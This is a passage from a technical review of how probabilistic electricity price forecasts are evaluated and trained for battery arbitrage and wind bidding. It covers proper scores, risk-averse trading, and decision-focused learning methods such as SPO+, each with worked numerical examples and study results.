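An owner can avoid these problems by using stochastic programming to choose the schedule with the highest average profit over many possible price curves, then placing orders for it without limits. No forecast can then earn more on average than the true one, so profit is a proper score. Hirsch and Ziel prove that it isn't strictly proper, meaning that a wrong forecast can earn as much on average as the true one.

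A one-hour battery limited to one cycle a day has 277 possible decisions: it can choose one of 276 pairs of a buying hour and a later selling hour, or stay idle. Since the number of possible forecasts is unlimited, many of them must lead to the same decision and the same profit, even if some are far from the truth.

The tie no longer holds when the battery changes. In this example, a one-hour and a four-hour battery are both lossless, have a power of 1 MW and run at most one cycle.

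| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected price | 20 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 90 |
| Forecast | 20 | 80 | 79 | 78 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 90 |

With this forecast, the one-hour battery buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 8, which is the best possible trade and earns 70 euros on average. The four-hour battery should buy in the first four hours and sell in the last four, which would earn 190 euros, but the forecast leads it to buy in hours 1 and 5 and sell in hours 2 and 8, which earns 30.

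Risk-averse owners, who care about the whole range of possible profits, use more of the forecast, but they can't identify the true one either. The uncertainty of a trade depends on the spread of the difference between the prices in two hours. If the true prices are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 euros, their difference has a standard deviation of 14.1 euros. A forecast that doubles both standard deviations to 20 euros and wrongly gives the prices a correlation of 0.75 produces the same standard deviation for the difference, so the owner's calculation gives the same result.

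According to Hirsch and Ziel, a company whose battery and strategy won't change can rank forecasts by profit alone, while a company that expects to change its portfolio needs a forecast that is good in general, and a strictly proper score is a better measure of this. They place most companies between these two extremes.

### Seven models and an owner who fears losses

Their test on German prices compared seven models:

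- "climatology", which draws random days from the past;
- a naive model, which repeats the prices of the same weekday a week earlier and adds past errors;
- two versions of the LEAR regression, one adding past errors and the other normally distributed ones;
- three versions of a more flexible regression called DLENAR, which forecasts the spread of each hour's price as well as its level.

The three DLENAR versions give the same forecast for any single hour. One treats the hours as independent, another uses the correlations found in past data, and the last estimates those correlations separately for each weekday. All three have a CRPS of 10.8, because the CRPS is calculated separately for each hour. The LEAR versions score 13.5 and 13.2, the naive model 29.2 and climatology 56.3.

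The three DLENAR versions, which had the best scores, earned the most when the battery maximised expected profit. They also earned the highest total profit with the quantile-based strategy, despite that strategy's flaws. Among the other models, however, profit under the quantile-based strategy reflected forecast quality less clearly. The naive model earned nearly as much as the LEAR version with past errors, although the naive model's CRPS was more than twice as high.

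The ranking changed when Hirsch and Ziel optimised the battery's trades for a risk-averse owner. They maximised the conditional value at risk, which is the average profit in the worst share of the forecast's scenarios, such as the worst 10%. The LEAR version with past errors earned the most when that share was 10% or 25%. A DLENAR version came first only at 50%, the least risk-averse setting.

That LEAR version also understated the risk. Each forecast implies a level that the day's result should fall below on 10% of days. With a one-hour battery and one cycle a day, the result fell below that level on about 32% of days for this LEAR version, 19% for DLENAR with correlated hours and 7% for climatology.

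Understating risk can raise profit. Suppose a battery owner can buy at an expected price of 60 euros and sell at an expected price of 80 euros, and the two prices are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 euros. The worst 10% of outcomes average a loss of 4.8 euros, so an owner who judges trades by that average stays idle and earns nothing. Under a forecast that halves the standard deviation, the worst 10% average a gain of 7.6 euros, so the owner trades and earns 20 euros on average. The false forecast leads to more profit, but the owner takes a risk that the trading rule was supposed to prevent.

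This may have happened with the LEAR model, because its errors came from the data it was fitted to, and such errors are usually smaller than those of real forecasts.

Accounting for risk by dividing profit by its standard deviation (the Sharpe ratio) doesn't make profit a reliable measure of forecast quality. Climatology, the least accurate model, had surprisingly high ratios in the risk-averse tests because its vague forecasts led to cautious trades with small but steady profits. A risk-averse owner also earned less with a battery limited to one purchase and one sale a day than with one that could spread its orders over many hours. The difference was largest for climatology and for DLENAR with independent hours, so testing only the simpler battery would have made those two models look worse than they are.

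Rare events make profit an even less reliable measure of forecast quality. Imannezhad, Soederberg and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-aware battery arbitrage optimisation using Quantile-Based Price Forecast Error Adjustment*, planned the trades of a 50 MWh battery in South Australia on 12 chosen days in 2025. They corrected the market operator's forecast with the average of its most extreme recent errors, raising the price at which the battery expected to buy and lowering the price at which it expected to sell. The battery earned more with the corrected forecast than with the original on 8 of the 12 days.

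The corrected forecast's daily figures nevertheless add up to about 712,000 Australian dollars, against 776,000 for the plain forecast. On 2 July the battery sold too early and missed a price spike, which cost about 85,000 dollars. Without that day, the corrected forecast would have been 3% ahead. The 10% gain that Imannezhad and colleagues report comes from an extended version, which keeps some energy in reserve and sells it when the actual price approaches the legal maximum.

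### Three checks, and a score for the order of prices

Hirsch and Ziel recommend evaluating a probabilistic forecast with strictly proper scores, diagnostics that match the owner's objective, and economic results such as profit. The evidence for a model is strong if all three agree, and any differences point to what the model does well and badly.

The paper's own diagnostic for a risk-averse owner takes the trades chosen with one model and measures how well each of the other models predicted the bad outcomes of those trades. If other models predicted them better than the model used to choose the trades, that model deserves little trust. The DLENAR versions predicted the bad outcomes best for the trades of all seven models. Climatology did surprisingly well on the trades of the LEAR models, which is a poor result for LEAR that total profit did not show.

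They also extended the rank measures used for point forecasts to probabilistic ones. The obvious method, averaging Kendall's tau between each possible price curve in the forecast and the actual prices, rewards overconfidence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the hours, ranked by price, will be in one order and a 30% chance that they will be in exactly the reverse order. A forecaster who lists the two orders in those proportions has an expected average tau of 0.16, while one who lists only the more likely order has 0.40.

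The score of Hirsch and Ziel corrects this by also counting how strongly the forecast's curves agree with one another. Up to a constant, it is half the average tau between pairs of forecast curves minus the average tau between the forecast curves and the actual prices. Lower scores are better, so the honest forecaster, with 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08, now beats the overconfident one, with 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The score is proper, but a forecast with the right order and the wrong price levels can score as well as the true distribution.

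In the German test, DLENAR scored 0.662 with correlated hours and 0.681 with independent hours, a difference that the CRPS can't measure. Otherwise, the score ranked the seven models in the same order as the CRPS, so the test doesn't show whether the score is a better guide to profit than the CRPS.

### Forecasting the profit instead of the prices

In August 2026, Weron and Maciejowska forecast the distribution of a battery's profit. They take a single price forecast for each hour of the next day and add the forecast errors from all 24 hours of a past day, which gives one possible price curve. Because the errors come from the same day, the curve preserves the usual relationships between hourly prices. Repeating this with many past days gives many curves, and each curve gives a profit for every pair of charging and discharging hours. The battery trades in the pair with the highest median profit,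 but stays idle if the probability of a loss exceeds a threshold.

The methods they compared differ mainly in where the errors come from. The simplest, in-sample errors, measures them on the same data used to fit the model and so understates the uncertainty. Quantile regression forecasts each hour separately, so they had to assume that the hours are independent. Their preferred method, multiple split, repeatedly divides the past year at random into days for fitting the model and days for measuring its errors. Its averaged version combines models fitted to four lengths of data.

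The test used a 1 MWh, one-hour battery and prices for 2022 to 2024. These shares of perfect-foresight profit assume an operating cost of 40 euros per cycle, roughly the German grid fee for energy-intensive industry.

| Method | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy at hour 4 and sell at hour 20 | 14.7% | −150.2% |
| Single-value forecast, trades every day | 80.4% | 40.2% |
| Single-value forecast, idle if it predicts a loss | 83.0% | 61.4% |
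| Quantile regression, averaged | 81.0% | 61.6% |
| In-sample errors | 83.8% | 64.1% |
| Multiple split, averaged | 85.5% | 67.0% |

In Spain, even an owner with perfect foresight would have traded on only 57% of days, and the option of staying idle was worth more than any improvement to the forecast.

The methods' ranking by CRPS of the hourly prices was almost unrelated to their ranking by profit. In Germany, averaged quantile regression had the best price CRPS but came fifth of the seven probabilistic methods by profit, while in-sample errors had the worst price CRPS and came third. The published figures for all seven methods give a Spearman correlation between the two rankings of −0.04 in Germany and 0.00 in Spain, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the CRPS is instead calculated for the forecast profits and averaged over all 276 pairs of hours, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.54.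 These are rough estimates because they rest on only seven methods, but the difference is large.

The averaged quantile regression forecast each hour well but profit poorly, because treating hours as independent overstates the uncertainty of a price difference. Its 95% intervals for the German profit contained the outcome 97.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for averaged multiple split and 91.6% for in-sample errors. The CRPS of the profit forecast scores every pair of hours, whereas the min-max price deviation effectively calculates the profit lost on the pair the battery chose. The CRPS is therefore fairer evidence that a measure of quality can follow value if it is applied to the quantity the decision depends on.

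Weron and Maciejowska say that the three most profitable methods also had the lowest CRPS for profit. Averaged over all pairs of hours, this is true in Spain but not in Germany, where the method using in-sample errors ranked fifth by that measure. As with the LEAR model, this method understated the risk and earned more than its accuracy would suggest.

They report that averaged multiple split earned 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points more of the perfect-foresight profit than the single-value forecast, or about 1,600 euros more in Germany and 1,400 in Spain over the three years. It also reduced losses on bad days. In Germany, the loss exceeded on only 5% of trading days fell from 21.77 to 13.82 euros.

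However, the thresholds for staying idle were the ones that turned out most profitable, which no owner could have known in advance. In Germany this has little effect on the comparison between probabilistic methods, because multiple split led at almost every threshold. But it makes all of them look better relative to the single-value forecast, whose rule of staying idle when it predicts a loss needed no tuning. Without operating costs, the single-value forecast did about as well, earning 90.4% of perfect-foresight profit against 90.9% in Germany and 87.6% against 86.7% in Spain.

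## Training a forecast for the decision it serves

Forecasters usually train a model to make small errors, and a battery owner or wind producer then decides with whatever comes out. Decision-focused learning trains the model on the result of the decision instead. During training, the forecast goes into the scheduling problem, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the money that the resulting schedule loses. The measure of that loss is regret:

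regret = profit under perfect foresight − profit with the forecast

On the four-hour day with prices of 30, 34, 66 and 70 euros, the owner who follows forecast B earns 32 euros instead of 40, so the forecast's regret is 8 euros.

### Why regret has no slope

Most forecasting models learn by gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This works for squared error because any change in the forecast changes the error.

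Forecast B predicts 38 euros for hour 1 and 30 for hour 2, so the owner buys in hour 2. If the forecast for hour 2 rises to 31 or 35, the owner still buys in hour 2 and the regret is still 8. Once it rises above 38, the owner switches to hour 1 and the regret drops to 4. Regret is therefore a step function of the forecast. Its slope is zero between the jumps, so gradient descent that started at forecast B would stay there.

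Other measures, such as the min-max price deviation, have the same problem. The review *Deep Learning for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) lists this deviation among the custom losses for training price models. It changes only when the forecast's cheapest or most expensive hour changes, so it needs some kind of smoothing before a model can learn from it.

### A stand-in with a slope

Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed the best-known remedy in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017). They replaced regret with a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimise, and called it SPO+. For a battery it is

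surrogate loss = best profit at the comparison prices − 2 × profit of the perfect-foresight schedule at the forecast prices + best profit at the actual prices

where each comparison price is twice the forecast minus the actual price.

For forecast B, the comparison prices are 46, 26, 74 and 58, and the best trade at those prices earns 48 euros. The perfect-foresight schedule, which buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 4, earns 40 euros at the actual prices and would earn 26 euros at the forecast prices. The loss is therefore 48 − 2 × 26 + 40 = 36.

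The slope comes from comparing two schedules. The best schedule at the comparison prices buys in hour 2 and sells in hour 3, while the perfect-foresight schedule buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 4. Lowering the forecast in hours 1 and 3 and raising it in hours 2 and 4 therefore reduces the loss. The table shows two such steps of 2.50 euros each.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Surrogate loss | Regret |
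|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast B | 38 | 30 | 70 | 64 | 36 | 8 |
| After one step | 35.5 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 16 | 8 |
| After two steps | 33 | 35 | 65 | 69 | 0 | 0 |

The first step leaves the regret unchanged, but the surrogate loss shows that the forecast is moving the right way. In real training, each parameter change affects every day's forecast, so the program can't correct each day separately like this.

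The surrogate loss is never smaller than the regret, and it is convex in the forecast, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck. It is zero for forecast A, which is 15 euros too high in every hour but leads to the best trade. Elmachtoub and Grigas also proved a consistency result, which supports using the surrogate in place of regret. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) added bounds on how much regret can remain when the surrogate loss is close to its minimum. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) extends the method to robust optimisation and trains on the same surrogate because regret itself is too hard to minimise.

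### Smoothing, noise and rankings

Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, differentiated through the optimisation itself. This requires a decision that changes gradually with the forecast, and a quadratic cost makes it do so. Suppose a battery can trade up to 1 MWh, each MWh costs 4 euros in wear, and the training problem adds a cost of 5 euros times the square of the amount traded. The best amount is then

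amount = (forecast price difference − 4) ÷ 10

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At a forecast difference of 9 euros, the battery trades 0.5 MWh, and one more euro in the forecast adds 0.1 MWh. If the actual difference is 12 euros, that extra 0.1 MWh earns 80 cents, so the program knows that it should raise the forecast. Below 4 euros and above 14 the amount no longer changes, and the slope is zero again. A larger quadratic cost widens the useful range, but it also makes the battery in training less like the real one. Donti and colleagues tested their method on inventory, power-station scheduling and battery arbitrage, and it outperformed conventional training.

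Perturbation instead adds random noise to the forecast prices many times, finds the best schedule each time and averages the schedules. Each schedule still jumps as the forecast changes, but the average changes smoothly. If the noise in each hour has a standard deviation of 10 euros, hour 1 of forecast B is cheaper than hour 2 in about 29% of draws. Raising the forecast for hour 2 by one euro increases that to 31%. The perfect-foresight schedule always buys in hour 1, so training lowers the forecast for hour 1 and raises it for hour 2, which brings the average schedule closer to the perfect-foresight one. Berthet et al. and Blondel et al. developed the method in 2020. According to *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty* (2026), others have since adapted it to storage, both for arbitrage and for predicting how storage owners behave. Its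 drawback is that every random draw requires solving the scheduling problem again.

Ranking losses reduce that work. In *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank*, Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) trained models to rank possible decisions by profit. In the four-hour day, the four sensible trades earn 40, 36, 36 and 32 euros at the actual prices. At forecast B's prices they would earn 26, 34, 32 and 40 euros, so the best trade looks like the worst. A ranking loss penalises the 14-euro gap between those two trades at forecast B's prices, and the gap shrinks gradually as the forecast improves. Training can reuse a stored list of schedules instead of solving the problem at each step, but the model learns nothing about schedules missing from the list.

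### Learned bids for wind farms

Wind producers used a simpler version of this approach much earlier. Their bid is itself a forecast of output, and they can bid any amount, so the penalty changes smoothly with the bid. Training a model on the pinball loss, weighted by the average penalties, therefore trains it for the bidding decision. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation* traces this practice to Bremnes (2004) and Pinson and colleagues (2007).

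Muñoz, Morales and Pineda (2020), in *Feature-Driven Improvement of Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading*, made the bid a linear function of known data, including forecasts that grid operators publish for neighbouring regions. They chose the coefficients that would have led to the lowest past penalties by solving a linear programme, which takes little computation. For the combined wind output of western Denmark, this improved on the grid operator's forecast and reduced balancing costs. Morales, Muñoz and Pineda (2023), in *Prescribing Net Demand for Two-Stage Electricity Generation Scheduling*, applied the same idea to the system operator, learning from past data which estimate of net demand (demand minus renewable output) leads to the lowest total cost. The operator then doesn't have to solve the two-level clearing problem for every auction, which was the complaint about that approach.

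Honglin Wen and Pierre Pinson extended the idea to several producers in *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets*. Four wind farms sell together through a manager, but the forecasts for the farms don't add up to the forecast for the whole group. Reconciliation adjusts the forecasts so that they add up, usually by minimising squared error. Wen and Pinson minimised the farms' imbalance costs instead. They maximised the product of the four farms' gains over bidding alone, which prevents the group from profiting at one farm's expense.

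They tested this with two years of Danish prices and American wind data, with bids one hour ahead. The four farms together earned these average profits:

| Method | Profit (euros per hour) |
|---|---|
| Each farm bids alone | 100.63 |
| Joint bid, sum of the farms' forecasts | 101.20 |
| Joint bid, reconciled for accuracy | 101.26 |
| Joint bid, reconciled for value | 101.94 |

Training for value instead of accuracy raised profit by 0.7%, and each of the four farms gained. Nearly half of the total improvement came from bidding together, because the farms' errors partly cancel. Most of the profit is the value of the energy itself, which no forecast can change, so the gain is a larger share of imbalance costs than of profit.

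In simulations with fixed penalties, the value-trained forecasts had an RMSE of 0.67 to 0.70 MW at most settings, against about 0.60 MW for those trained for accuracy. But when the farms supplied the 75% quantile, their best bid, reconciling these bids to minimize squared error mostly earned them less than bidding alone.

A loss function based on economic value can turn out to be a standard one. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) describes an entry in HEFTCom2024, a forecasting and trading competition. The entrants derived how much revenue they would lose from a power forecast error under their bidding strategy. If the price forecast was right on average, the lost revenue grew with the square of the error, so they trained their trading model on squared error.

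### Batteries and weak baselines

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage*, applied the surrogate loss to battery trading and added squared error to it with an adjustable weight. On six years of hourly PJM prices, a battery using their neural network earned 29.86 dollars a day, compared with 30.71 with perfect foresight. With the same network trained only on squared error, it earned 20.33 dollars, so decision-focused training raised profit by 47%.

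That baseline was weak, however. A random forest, a standard method trained only for accuracy, earned 28.94 dollars, which reduces the gain to 3%. The results for a simple linear model suggest why the baseline did so badly. Its RMSE (on the logarithm of prices) was 3.4 when it was trained on squared error, but as low as 0.65 with the combined loss. A linear model fully fitted to minimise squared error should have close to the lowest RMSE any linear model can reach, so the training on squared error had evidently stopped too early. Sang and colleagues also chose their test days at random from the six years, so the models had trained on days both before and after each test day. A real trader would not have data from the later days.

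The combination of losses mattered more than the surrogate itself. The linear model earned $14.59 a day when trained on the surrogate alone, and up to $28.65 when the loss also put a large weight on squared error.

To reduce computation during training, Smets, Tanneau and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Machine Learning Proxies for Energy Storage Systems*, used proxies, machine-learning models that imitate the battery's optimisation, instead of solving it repeatedly. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) applies decision-focused learning to small local grids.

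### A penalty for the wrong direction

Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, avoided solving any optimisation during training. Their model forecasts the price difference between two hours after energy losses, and they trained it on a directional loss:

loss = size of the error + extra penalty if the forecast has the wrong sign

When the forecast and actual differences have opposite signs, the loss includes an extra penalty of three times the absolute value of their product. If the actual difference is 2 and the forecast is 6, the error and the loss are both 4. If the forecast is −2, the error is still 4 but the loss is 16, because a battery that followed the forecast would trade in the wrong direction.

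This loss pushes forecasts toward zero. Suppose a price difference has an 80% chance of being 2 and a 20% chance of being −2. A forecast of 2 minimizes the expected absolute error, and a forecast of 1.2 minimizes the expected squared error. A forecast of zero minimizes the expected directional loss, so the battery stays idle. This may explain why the models trained this way were among those that traded least often.

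In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Serafin and Weron compared the losses on German day-ahead prices for 2021 to 2024. Their battery traded at most once a day, and only if the forecast price difference exceeded a threshold. Each cycle cost 100 euros, based on a cell price of 300 euros per kWh and a lifetime of 3,000 cycles. Models trained on the directional loss were among the best by total profit in 2023 and 2024. In 2022, when prices were highest and most volatile, models trained on squared error earned the most. When cycles cost nothing, the models that traded most often earned the most, so the best training loss depends on the battery's costs.

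They favour the directional loss mainly because of profit per trade and profit relative to risk. But profit per trade generally rises with the threshold, because the battery skips the less profitable trades, even when skipping them lowers total profit. Hirsch and Ziel object more generally that forecasters often develop such losses ad hoc, and Serafin and Weron say they chose the factor of three arbitrarily.

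Results from the intraday market are also modest. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) reports a 200-day test of a model trained with a custom loss. The model earned the most at the middle settings of one trading strategy, but overall, profits differed little between methods.

### Decision-focused training against an average of three forecasts

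Mukherjee and Panda gave decision-focused learning a harder test, on prices from the Indian day-ahead market. They trained five versions and compared them with ordinary forecasts over 1,158 days, from July 2023 to August 2026. The 1 MW, four-hour battery had a round-trip efficiency of 85% and would have earned 6.67 million rupees a year with perfect foresight. The table leaves out two of the three linear versions, which did about as well as the one shown.

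| Forecast | Regret (thousand rupees a year) | Share of perfect-foresight profit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three ordinary forecasts | 243 | 96.4% |
| Regression that drops unhelpful inputs | 271 | 95.9% |
| Decision-focused neural network | 290 | 95.7% |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | 294 | 95.6% |
| Decision-focused linear model | 309 | 95.4% |
| Simple regression | 317 | 95.2% |
| Decision-focused model with random noise | 350 | 94.8% |
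| Previous day's prices | 414 | 93.8% |

The neural network with decision-focused training had 9% less regret than the simple regression. But averaging the simple regression with two other ordinary forecasts reduced regret by 23%, without using any information about the battery. On 53 later days, when most prices were at the legal maximum, the simple regression had the lowest regret, below all five decision-focused versions. In a German test the ranking was the same, but the gap between the average and the best decision-focused version was not statistically significant.

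Mukherjee and Panda had found the three-forecast average in earlier work on the same data, so the long test may overstate its performance. They also didn't reproduce the methods of Smets and colleagues or other published versions, which might have done better.

### Why the mean is hard to beat

These small gains have a theoretical explanation. If a battery owner places orders without limit prices, the average profit of any schedule equals its profit at the average prices. To maximize average profit, the owner therefore needs only the true mean price of each hour. Mukherjee and Panda divide the expected regret into two parts. One arises because nobody knows tomorrow's prices, and no forecast can remove it. The other disappears if the forecast equals the true mean, so decision-focused training can help only to the extent that the ordinary model gets the mean wrong.

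For the same reason, squared error suits such a battery better than absolute error. Suppose the price in one hour will be 30 euros with a probability of 60% and 70 euros otherwise, and the price in another hour is certain to be 40 euros. A model trained on absolute error forecasts the median, which is 30 euros for the first hour, so an owner who follows it buys then, at an average cost of 46 euros. The owner would instead buy in the second hour and pay 40 euros if the model were trained on squared error, because it would then forecast the mean.

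Wind bidding differs from battery arbitrage because the mean forecast is often the wrong bid, and value-oriented training can correct that. For a battery, such training can only help a flawed model by shifting its errors to where they lose less money. This doesn't hold for every battery, because an owner who fears losses or uses limit prices also needs more than the mean forecast.

### Forecasts that no longer mean anything

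Maciejowska and colleagues object that a forecast trained on profit is hard to interpret because it may estimate neither the mean price nor the median. Forecast A has zero regret, but a retailer who used it to budget for power would overestimate the price by 15 euros.

This happened in India with one of the linear versions, which started from the simple regression and learned from the surrogate loss plus squared error. In its first year, its forecasts were on average about 2,450 rupees per MWh too high, in a market with a legal maximum of 12,000 and later 10,000. The same error in every price barely affects the schedule, so the surrogate loss barely reacts to it, and the model adapted too slowly when prices changed. Mukherjee and Panda then lowered any forecast above the maximum to the maximum, which removed some of the price differences that the battery needed. The battery's regret was 652,000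 rupees a year, against 445,000 with the simple regression.

They found two remedies. Longer training reduced the average error to about 430 rupees and the regret to 458,000 rupees. In the other, which they call anchoring, the model learns only the shape of the day's prices and takes the daily average from the simple regression. Replacing the existing forecasts' daily average with the regression's reduced the regret to 493,000 rupees. Anchoring makes the daily average meaningful as a price again, but not the individual hourly values.

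Training took little computing time in this case. The longer training required solving the scheduling problem about a million times, but took less than seven minutes on one processor core for a year of forecasts. The shorter training took half a minute. Longer training didn't reduce regret on the later test days and increased it for the neural network, probably because the network had fitted the details of past decisions too closely. Problems with many power stations or price scenarios take much longer to solve, so the computing demands that Maciejowska and colleagues warn about matter more for them.

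### New batteries and shared forecasts

A forecast trained for one battery can perform poorly with another. Forecast D, from the six-hour example, has no regret with a one-hour battery but a regret of 40 euros with a two-hour one. An owner who buys a new battery, or whose battery loses efficiency with age, may therefore have to retrain the model. Mukherjee and Panda retrained their neural network for eight combinations of duration, efficiency, wear cost and starting charge. The average of the three ordinary forecasts needed no retraining and had lower regret than the network in all eight, by 21,000 to 60,000 rupees a year.

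Maciejowska and colleagues also object that many companies can't retrain their forecasts, because they buy one forecast for several departments. A forecast trained to maximize the battery's profit could mislead the risk department, and no single loss function would suit every department.

A company can still keep the shared forecast accurate and add a small model for each decision, as Muñoz and colleagues did when they turned published wind forecasts into bids. In Wen and Pinson's simulations, the four farms could supply ordinary mean forecasts, which the reconciliation model turned into good bids. When the farms shared nearly all of the joint costs, they earned almost the same as when they supplied quantiles. This approach requires past forecasts and outcomes for training, which a company may not have if it has just changed its forecast supplier.

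### Changing the decision rule instead

In *Predict-then-Optimize or Predict-and-Optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) studied classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. A company can account for these costs when it trains the model, when it acts on the predictions, or both. Falezza cites their finding that the decision rule matters more than the training method. Their problems were not about energy, so the result may not carry over directly to batteries.

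The battery studies support the same conclusion. In Weron and Maciejowska's study, a battery in Spain gained more from being able to stay idle than from better forecasts. In Serafin and Weron's test, the battery lost heavily at low thresholds when a cycle cost 100 euros, whichever loss function was used to train the forecast. A battery with a threshold of 40 euros accepts trades that the owner already expects to lose money on, and a better-trained forecast can't prevent that.
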